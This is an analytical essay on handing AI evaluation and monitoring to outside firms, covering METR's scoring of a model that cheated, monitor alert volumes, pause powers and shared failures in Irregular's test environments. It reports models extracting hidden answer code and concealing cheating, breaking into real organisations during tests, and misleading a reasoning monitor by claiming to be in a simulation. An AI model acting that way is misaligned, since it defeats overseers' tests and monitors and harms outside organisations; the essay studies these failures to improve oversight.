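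Skilled people are harder to get quickly. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Between late August and late November 2026, METR published its Hugging Face findings, an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, the results of its work on OpenAI's monitoring, an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and new capability measurements. In that period it also moved six people into Anthropic and agreed to study OpenAI's largest training run. Nearly all of this work concerned just two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

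AI may eventually make evaluators more productive, but it cannot yet do some of their most important work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. For example, it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer to a task. More time and staff would not have solved this problem.

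| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving out the four tasks gives 50% (three of six), but the result is more uncertain because there is less data. METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks by excluding cheating attempts. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

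The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about four and a half doublings. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, so the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If OpenAI had relied on METR's conclusion, it would therefore have been relying partly on its own results.

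A contract could specify the scoring rule in advance, so that nobody could choose the most convenient figure afterwards. But the rule would not show whether a model that took a shortcut was unable to solve the problem without it or had just found the shortcut first. METR's usual rule counts both cases as failures, so it may understate the ability of a model that cheats a lot.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart has the opposite problem and overstates what models can do in practice, because benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. He points to OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI, which suggest that models manage much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than a forecast based on METR's chart would predict.

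Even if Naam is right about useful work, that doesn't show that the models are less dangerous. Someone who wants a model to write reliable software cares whether it can finish the job within the rules, but a safety evaluator also has to consider what it can achieve by breaking them. The same time horizon can therefore be too high for judging useful work and too low for judging danger.

Kinniment and colleagues responded to some of these problems in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed. Open-ended tests also need people to judge the answers, which makes the shortage of staff worse.

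Misbehaviour is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and sometimes concealed what it had done. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to distinguish better behaviour from better concealment in an ordinary test before release, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

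### Whether findings change decisions

Outside findings have changed developers' documents and methods. METR's questions led Anthropic to revise its 2025 risk report, and outside comments led OpenAI to change how it tested gpt-oss. Evidence that outside findings change decisions about releasing models is harder to find.

This is partly because of timing. METR's reviews of October 2025 and May 2026 covered models that Anthropic had already released, so they could not have delayed those releases. Its review of November 2026 covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. Tests before release come early enough, but METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no reliable figure for OpenAI to act on. Some delays may also go unreported, since a developer has little reason to announce that an outsider found a problem its own staff had missed.

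The clearest test yet of how far developers could rely on outside evaluators' results began in November. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

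METR based its review on its study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that the pace had doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A year's progress at the old pace would take about nine months at the low end of that range and four months at the high end. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

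Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its own policy, along with new safety and security measures. If Anthropic then announces that its models have crossed the threshold and tightens its precautions, METR's finding may have contributed. But McCandlish had already reached many of the same conclusions, so it will be hard to tell how much METR's work mattered. A case where Anthropic and METR disagreed would better test whether Anthropic acts on outside findings.

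Outsiders could also gain more influence through Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trust had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time. The company's managers would find a review ordered by the trust harder to ignore than one they had arranged themselves.

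Embedded evaluators may be better placed to influence decisions, because they can raise a problem while a company is still training a model. It is too early to judge whether they do so in practice. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contained no report from the six people who had started working inside Anthropic three weeks earlier.

### What outsiders add to an internal team

Defenders of outside evaluation can reply that the developer's own staff face many of the same problems. A model that cheats in METR's tests may also cheat in OpenAI's, and OpenAI has admitted that it probably could not reliably catch deliberate underperformance. A company's own staff can also miss trouble. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of misbehaviour in the Hugging Face incident to realise that its own models were responsible.

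This reply is a good argument for adding outside evaluators to an internal team, but a weaker one for replacing the team. Suppose a developer's models contain 100 dangerous flaws, and no existing method can reveal 20 of them. The internal team finds 70 of the other 80. Outsiders have less time and know the systems less well, so they find only 48 of the 80, including 6 of the 10 that the internal team missed.

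| Who tests | Flaws missed |
|---|---|
| Internal team only | 30 |
| Both | 24 |
| Outsiders only | 52 |

Adding the outsiders catches six more flaws, while replacing the internal team with them lets through 22 more. This assumes that the internal team looks as hard as it can. If commercial pressure led it to find only 40 of the 80, it would miss 60 flaws in total, and the outsiders alone would find more. A developer whose managers discourage bad news might therefore be safer relying on outsiders, but those managers are also the least likely to choose that or to act on what the outsiders find.

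METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report shows how an outside evaluator and a developer's own staff can work together. Anthropic might have published its first, mistaken answer if METR had not asked for details about the training. Anthropic's staff knew where to look for the answer, and without them METR could only have reported that its question had gone unanswered.

Developers could rely on outsiders more fully for narrower tests. A biology evaluator with a good set of questions and enough time can produce a result that does not depend on the developer's account of its own training. The developer could state in advance which score would stop the release, and promise not to release the model until the evaluator had finished. The 2024 post called commitments like this unlikely without regulation. For Astra, if SecureBio had needed the full 20 business days, such a promise would have meant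 waiting at least 16 more.

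## Handing over continuous monitoring and response

Monitoring is harder to hand over than evaluation partly because the provider has to catch harm as it happens. A developer that waits 16 more days for a biology test loses 16 days of sales, but it may have only minutes to respond if one of its own AI agents starts deleting safety records.

The provider also needs far more sensitive data. An evaluator can often work with a copy of the model and a set of documents that the developer has checked for secrets, but a monitor has to see what agents do as they work, including the code they edit, the files they open and the messages they send each other. This material arrives continuously, too fast for the developer to check before the provider sees it.

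Much of the activity being monitored makes sense only to someone who knows the company. Suppose an agent deletes 4,000 files at two in the morning. An engineer may have asked it to clean up after an experiment, or it may be destroying evidence of a mistake. The engineer could tell which in a minute, but an outside provider would first have to find out who she is and wake her up.

An evaluator's job can end with a report, but a monitor's alarm is useful only if someone then stops the agent. The client must therefore either give the provider the power to stop it or keep enough of its own staff on call to do so.

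### How managed security services work

Many companies already pay an outside firm to watch their computer networks for intruders, which the industry calls a managed security service. A typical one works like this:

1. The client installs software that records events on its computers, such as logins and file transfers, and sends these logs to the provider.
2. The provider's software compares the events with known signs of an attack and raises alerts.
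3. Analysts working in shifts sort the alerts. They discard the obvious false alarms, investigate the rest and often contact the client to ask whether it expected the activity.
4. Someone acts. Some contracts let the provider cut an infected computer off from the network at once, while others let it only notify the client.

The response to an attack can fail even when detection and reporting work. In 2013 attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Monitoring software detected the attackers' programs, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alerts to Target's security staff in Minneapolis. Nobody stopped the theft until the US authorities contacted the company nearly two weeks later.

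Evidence on detection times is easier to find than evidence on missed alerts. In the break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time from break-in to discovery was 11 days. In more than half of these cases, the victim first heard about the problem from an outsider. These figures mix companies that had a monitoring provider with companies that did not, so they don't show whether hiring one helps. They also leave out attacks that nobody discovered. A provider's own record leaves these out too, so a client would have to stage attacks to learn the provider's miss rate, much like the planted test cases described earlier.

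Security providers can use what they learn from one client to protect others, an advantage that an outside monitor of AI agents would partly lack. A provider that sees a new attack on one bank can look for it at fifty others, because the banks run much of the same software. AI developers build many of their internal tools themselves, so what a provider learns at one developer may not help much at the next.

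### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a developer's agents take 1 million actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones every day. Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of actions correctly.

Most of the work is therefore sorting the alerts. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, a day's alerts take 84 hours, enough to occupy ten or eleven people. If outside reviewers need 15 minutes for each, because they have to find out what the agent was supposed to be doing, the same work takes more than thirty people. An outside firm that sends only eleven can check about a third of the alerts.

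A monitor that caught every harmful action would find just one more every ten days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, because it would leave reviewers only about 100 false alarms a day.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses the companies' own reports to show that developers face similar proportions in practice. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and staff then review about 50. If 100 of the 100,000 were serious and staff picked their 50 at random, they would have only a 5% chance of seeing any of them, so finding serious cases depends almost entirely on how well the filters select transcripts. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human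 review.

OpenAI's monitor raises far fewer alerts. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, it checked tens of millions of coding sessions by internal agents in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. That is nearly 50 a week, about as many as Anthropic's staff review. No real session triggered the highest level of alert.

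The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary of work by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. It also points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass through the later filters to reach a person.

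The share of attacks a company catches could be much lower than the share its monitor flags. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 60% of those and reviewers recognise 80% of what they see, the company catches about 43% of attacks, though it could still truthfully report that its monitor flags 90%.

### Software, review, testing and the power to halt

An AI developer could hand over four different tasks, and they differ greatly in how much the outsider has to see and decide.

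| Task | What the outsider needs | Current practice at frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the monitoring software | Little, if the software runs on the client's computers | OpenAI and Anthropic have built their own monitors |
| Review flagged cases | Transcripts, context and quick answers from engineers | The developer's own AI systems and staff; no known handover |
| Test the developer's monitor | Access for some weeks and permission to stage attacks | METR and Apollo Research have tested monitors at both companies |
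| Halt an agent or a training run | Control over running systems | The developer's own staff; no known handover |

Companies can already buy software that monitors AI agents. In February 2026 Apollo Research introduced Watcher, which monitors agents that write and run code. Its real-time version runs on the client's computers alongside an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher*. It scores every action for risk and can block one before it happens. The client keeps authority over the monitor because its own security team sets the rules. A companion program shows the team patterns across many sessions.

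Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* claims that the product catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions. Watcher adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running the agents, and a lighter version adds 1% to 3%. These are the seller's own figures. With a million harmless actions a day, "fewer than 1%" could mean 1,000 false alarms or 9,000. Because Watcher can block actions automatically, many of these would interrupt an engineer's work instead of joining a queue for reviewers, and engineers who are interrupted too often will look for ways to switch it off.

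No frontier developer has publicly said that it relies on Watcher or a similar product to monitor its own research agents. A developer that did rely on one would depend on the supplier for updates, and updates can cause harm, as a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

There is no public sign that any frontier developer has let an outside firm review its monitoring alerts as they arrive. Embedded evaluators come closest. OpenAI is giving Apollo access to flagged behaviour and METR access to monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But Apollo and METR will study this material over weeks or months to reach conclusions, while OpenAI's staff will still handle each alert as it arrives.

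The rules for embedded evaluators would not work for live alerts. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in the same report that employees "help you find your blind spots". A provider that had to decide at two in the morning whether an agent was tidying up or destroying evidence would need standing permission to call any engineer in the company.

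An outside team would probably also hand much of the reading to AI, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident did, and get some unreliable summaries. The developer's own staff have the same problem, but they can more easily notice when a summary doesn't match what their agents were doing.

A developer could start by giving outsiders a sample of the alerts that its own staff have already closed. In the example with 1,010 alerts a day, a 5% sample is about 50 a day. The outsiders could take a week to review them, so they would not need to work nights or have the power to stop an agent. They would catch mistakes too late to prevent any resulting harm, but the developer would learn how often its reviewers were wrong.

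Developers have gone furthest in letting outsiders test their monitors. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Apollo has tested the systems that decide whether Claude Code and Codex may take their next action by planting failures of varying severity in records of real agents' work. Outside testing has found weaknesses in developers' monitoring, and Apollo is helping OpenAI fix some of them.

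Apollo sells a product that does much the same job as the monitors it tested, so a harsh report could help its sales. That is a reason to let a tester with nothing to sell, such as METR, repeat some of Apollo's work.

METR has also finished a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, according to Mowshowitz. Much will depend on what METR and OpenAI include in the broader assessment they are planning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators check whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they recognise harmful behaviour, and whether the right person reviews an alert in time. A study of the software alone would not cover the last of these.

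Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what AI monitors flag. They propose planting flaws throughout AI agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Reviewers may do poorly on such a test. In one trial the paper cites, people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour an option chose that option 86% of the time. A reviewer who reads an AI-written summary of an alert may be just as easy to steer.

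The outsiders leave once this testing is done, so none of it is monitoring. Developers change their agents and monitors constantly, so a result from March may be of little use for judging the system in September. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends continuous assessment with public reports at least every quarter. According to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*, Apollo is moving from external testing of monitors to working as an embedded evaluator, so that it can assess the whole monitoring system.

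### Who can stop the work

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They infer from public documents that staff should dismiss such an alert or pause the activity within 30 minutes.

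An outside provider that noticed the problem instantly would have saved only 15 minutes out of nearly three hours. It could have saved much more if it had been able to stop the run itself.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have given an outside monitor that power. Pistillo and colleagues report that company insiders, such as chief executives and safety committees, still make the most consequential decisions. Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would give emergency powers to cabinet secretaries, the FRONTIER Act to the Secretary of Commerce and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A secretary might order a shutdown in a crisis but would not handle the large number of alerts that come in each day.

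The developer's own staff may have too little reason to stop a run after an alert. Suppose an alert has a 1% chance of being real. Stopping the run would cost the developer $100,000, and a real incident would do $20 million of harm, $2 million of it to the developer. Stopping prevents $200,000 of expected harm, so it is worth the cost. But it saves the developer only $20,000, so the developer lets the run continue.

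An outside monitor that cared only about safety would stop this run. It would also stop a run when the chance was 0.1% and the expected harm only $20,000, because it would not pay for the delay. Charging the provider for every false stop would correct this, but would also give it the same reason the developer has to ignore doubtful alerts. A better rule might allow the provider a fixed number of stops a month, so that it saved them for the most worrying cases.

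The amount of work lost to a false alarm also depends on what the monitor stops. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If a monitor wrongly paused 1,000 of them a day for half an hour each, the company would lose 500 of its 720,000 daily agent-hours, or 0.07%. Developers could therefore let an outsider pause single agents without losing much work, and reserve the decision to end a large training run for their own senior staff.

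Pausing the agent is also safer than blocking one action at a time. Pistillo and colleagues note that most blocking monitors stop only the individual action, so the agent can keep trying other routes at machine speed. A half-hour pause gives a person time to look, if someone is free. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, and an outside firm could lend reviewers, though they would be new to the company.

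### The case for an outside monitor

An outside monitor has no product launch to protect, so it has less reason to explain away an alert. But like the auditors in Gujarat, it will want to please whoever can dismiss it, so someone other than the developer would need to appoint it or at least approve its dismissal.

Outsiders can also keep a record that the developer cannot quietly edit. After an incident, investigators need to know what the agents did, what the monitor flagged and who decided to carry on. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog about companies that build products on another firm's AI model warns that the evidence needed to explain a failure may be split between the two organisations. It recommends that they agree in advance on who can see the logs, how long to keep them, how quickly each side must respond and whom to call. The company using the model should be able to show, within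 one business day of a serious incident, what changed, who was affected and which controls failed. A developer with an outside monitor would need much the same agreement.

A developer could object that it can prove it hasn't altered its logs without handing them over. Each day it could send an outsider a digital fingerprint of that day's log, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered a single character. The outsider could then detect any later edits without learning what the log contains. This addresses the worry about tampering well and is much cheaper than outside monitoring. But a fingerprint can't show that the log was complete in the first place, so someone would still have to check occasionally that the agents' actions appear in it.

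### The case against, and what can be said in reply

Sending data to another company and waiting for its analysts takes time. Software that runs on the developer's own computers, such as Watcher, removes most of the technical delay. The delay from human review is harder to reduce. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes at least five people working ordinary hours, and few evaluators could spare five who know a developer's systems well.

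Monitoring also exposes the developer's secrets to the outsider. The developer could limit this by sending only the flagged cases, about 0.1% of all actions in the earlier example, but the outsider would then never see what the developer's monitor had missed. Adding a random sample of unflagged actions would not solve this, because the monitor misses only one harmful action every ten days. An outsider who read 1,000 unflagged actions a day would come across one about every 27 years. Staged attacks are a far better way to find out what the monitor misses.

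An outside provider that has to see everything can work in the developer's offices and on the developer's hardware, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. An outsider bound by that rule might be less of a risk than an employee who can join a rival immediately.

It is less clear who should pay when an outside monitor misses something. Suppose a developer's agents break into another company while the provider is on duty. The victim may blame both the developer and the provider, and a provider with a $2 million contract cannot cover $20 million of damage. The contract can at least define failure in a way that both sides can check, such as leaving a severe alert unopened for 30 minutes. It is much harder to prove that the provider should have recognised an attack.

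The provider's records may also end up in court. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A monitor that runs all year will collect far more material than one consultant, so a developer worried about disclosure might let it see less. The contract can require the provider to warn the developer about any legal demand for the records and to ask the court to keep them confidential. The contract can't remove the risk entirely, and it shouldn't, because the developer would have less reason to be honest if the records could never be used against it.

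Every outside connection gives attackers another way in. Stolen passwords and keys are among the most common ways to break into an organisation, and METR has already had a key stolen. Someone who took over a monitor's access might be able to copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards. Having the monitor work on site reduces this danger, and so does giving it read-only access. But a monitor with read-only access can't stop an agent. The developer could add one control that can only pause an agent. A thief who stole that control could disrupt the developer's research for a while, but could not use it to take the model.

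## Shared failures when many clients use one provider

If one firm held the pause control for five AI developers, anyone who stole that control could halt research at all five. Each developer might have chosen the firm for good reasons and negotiated sensible terms, but would have had little reason to ask how many others had chosen it too.

Concentration means that many clients depend on one provider, or a very few, for the same function. It can cause many clients to lose their provider at the same time, even if failures are no more frequent. Suppose ten developers use evaluators that each have a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, 0.5 developers a year will lose their evaluator, whether they use ten different ones or all use the same one. With ten evaluators, the failures usually come one at a time, and the affected developer can turn to one of the other nine. If all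 ten developers share one evaluator, there is a 5% chance each year that they all need a replacement at once, with no other evaluator to turn to.

### Why a second check may add little

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards, or harms several clients, at once. Nuclear reactor designers worry about this because three backup pumps are little use if the same flood stops them all.

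Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous models will get past both. But suppose 30% of each evaluator's misses have a shared cause, such as a set of test questions they both use that omits a particular danger. Then 3% of dangerous models get past both for that reason. Each evaluator's other misses, 7% of dangerous models, are independent, so both miss another 0.07², or about 0.5%. In total, about 3.5% get past both evaluators, three and a half times as many as the client would expect if it assumed independence.

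A third evaluator with the same weakness would bring the figure down only to 3.03%. Halving the shared part would help more, because two evaluators would then both miss about 2.2%, even if each still missed 10% in total.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Falcon, a program that watches business computers for attacks. The update made Windows machines crash, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but machines that kept crashing often could not download the correction, so staff had to repair many by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. These included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

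CrowdStrike had tested this part of Falcon several times. According to its own analysis, the new file required the program to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so they had not revealed that it was missing. An automatic checker then passed the file because it was also designed for 21. Several checks missed the same problem, so together they gave little more protection than one.

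Some clients had used a Falcon setting that kept important machines on an older version of the software, so that any fault would show up elsewhere first. But the setting did not cover the kind of update that failed, which went to old and new versions alike. Afterwards, CrowdStrike began to release such updates in stages and gave clients more control over when they received them.

### One test environment, four developers

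AI developers had a shared failure in 2026. To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators ask it to break into a fictional company on a simulated network. Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra, built exercises of this kind for several developers. In some of these exercises, the models had internet access by mistake, and a few broke into the systems of real organisations.

Nobody noticed the incidents until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted Anthropic to review its old tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the review began on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. Anthropic went through 141,006 runs in which Claude might have got online and found six that had reached a total of three real organisations. The two organisations it managed to contact at first had not detected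 anything. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026).

Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. In September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google also confirmed Irregular's role. Also in September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own, from January, in an exercise by the same partner, which SecurityWeek names as Irregular. The problem had therefore existed for about six months before anyone found it.

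It is still unclear how many incidents there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* treats the disclosures made up to August as one underlying issue arising from a single test scenario. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several incidents into one. He is surely right about counting the victims, but the common origin is more worrying for developers deciding whether to share a provider. Irregular acknowledges that models from several customers attacked the same real site because the site had the same name as a fictional target.

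UK AISI reported another incident in August, but it had given the models internet access on purpose, so the cause was different.

### Who answered for what

Irregular built the environments and chose the fictional names. The developers supplied models with some of their usual safeguards switched off, which is normal when an evaluator wants to measure a model's full ability. Their public statements divide the responsibility differently.

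| Developer | Explanation | What it accepted or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular left the internet open | Treated the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and set rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI | A misconfiguration in Irregular's environment | Announced a review of how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and incident notices with outside testers |
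| Meta | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Published preliminary findings and continued to investigate |
| Google | The model should not have had internet access | Told the three companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing |

Meta's spokesperson attributed the error to Irregular alone, in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). But two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask which of Meta's own standards for isolating such tests had applied, and whether its staff had watched the tests in real time.

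Anthropic's account shows why those were good questions. Its prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, because Anthropic believed this. The prompt therefore gave no protection against a mistake in the environment, and probably made things worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

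If Anthropic had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. Trying to open a web page from the test machine would have been much simpler and worked better, because the fault was in the environment before any model misbehaved. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline during tests is a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

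Irregular switched off the affected evaluation and began reviewing more of what models do during tests. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run in case someone has registered a matching web address. Semafor reports that Irregular cut internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them. This was sensible, but it meant that all of its clients lost the more realistic tests at the same time.

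Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Outside testers must now confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. They must also check that the model can complete the task, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another one. Prompts must specify what the model may and may not attack, and a monitor must be able to end a run that goes out of bounds.

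These rules would probably have prevented the incidents. But Anthropic applies the same list to every organisation that tests its models with reduced cyber safeguards, so anything missing from the list could become a weakness they all share. Letting testers add their own precautions and asking them to report gaps in the list would reduce that risk.

### Evaluators, tests and models in common

Irregular was central to these incidents because few firms do this work and many developers want it. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) notes that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. METR, which has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, has a similar position in the study of loss of control. It has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents in Irregular's environments.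 If METR's researchers were wrong about how a dangerous model behaves, they could look for the wrong signs at both companies.

Developers who use different evaluators can still rely on the same test. Suppose a set of 100 hacking tasks includes 15 that no model can solve because of a faulty file. A model that can solve 80% of the working tasks will score 68 instead of about 80. If developers have agreed to add safeguards at a score of 75, they will all release models of this strength without those safeguards. Comparing the developers' results won't expose the error, because the faulty file lowers everyone's score in much the same way.

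An evaluator that uses a developer's model to analyse that developer's tests adds another possible cause of shared failure. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading for the Hugging Face investigation, although it had taken part in the incident. Anthropic used Claude to look for more cases of Claude reaching the internet. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but it would be more so if another company's model had reviewed the same transcripts.

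A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents, those that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which look for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, reliably caught such behaviour.

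Using another company's model for analysis should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the mistakes of many language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

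### What a shared provider can do better

A provider with many clients may be better at its job because it can afford specialists and, like a network security firm, use what it learns from one client to protect others. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* claims this advantage, saying that work with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic gives the firm an early view of how models' abilities are changing.

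A provider's higher quality can easily outweigh the danger of concentration. Suppose one excellent evaluator misses 5% of dangerous models. Two weaker ones each miss 20%, and 30% of those misses have a shared cause while the rest are independent. The weaker pair together would miss about 8% (0.06 + 0.14²), so a developer would be safer with the excellent evaluator alone.

The 2026 incidents give some support to the claim about spotting patterns. OpenAI heard about the fault within two days of Anthropic telling Irregular. If each developer had hired a different firm, the other firms would have had to learn from public reports that they should look for something similar. However, a client noticed the problem first, even though only Irregular could see all the tests.

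A shared provider may also be reluctant to tell outsiders about a pattern. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that in early August Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Irregular had informed all the relevant developers in late July, but the public did not hear about Google's cases until September. Google said it had not disclosed them because its safety measures had worked, as Gemini stopped each time it identified a company as real. Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow its customers' statements. A provider has good reasons to let its clients speak first, but others running similar tests had to wait for a full account.

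Developers can learn about patterns without all hiring the same firm. The six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, which include all four developers in these incidents, share information about threats from frontier AI through a system the Forum runs. This system would be more useful if the Forum also let evaluators report their own mistakes and shared those reports with members.

### Using several providers

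Using more than one provider reduces the risk from concentration, but whether it is worth the money depends on how independent the providers are. Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one does $100 million of harm. With a single evaluator that misses 10% of dangerous models, the expected loss per model is $500,000. A second, fully independent evaluator cuts this to $50,000, saving $450,000. If the two evaluators share a cause of failure, as in the earlier example, the saving is only about $325,000. A second evaluation that costs $400,000 is therefore worth buying if the evaluators are fully independent, but not if they share that cause.

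A client can test whether two providers fail independently by giving both the same planted cases. Suppose each misses 10 out of 100. If their misses were independent, they would have about one in common, and the chance of four or more would be below 1%. A client that finds four should look for the reason before paying for both again. The providers may use the same AI model to read transcripts, or one may have copied its questions from the other.

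Separate providers can still share the same failures, so it is better to choose ones with different methods, test questions, software and funding sources. They can also do different kinds of work, so that one might measure what a model can do while another attacks the environment in which the first one tests it.

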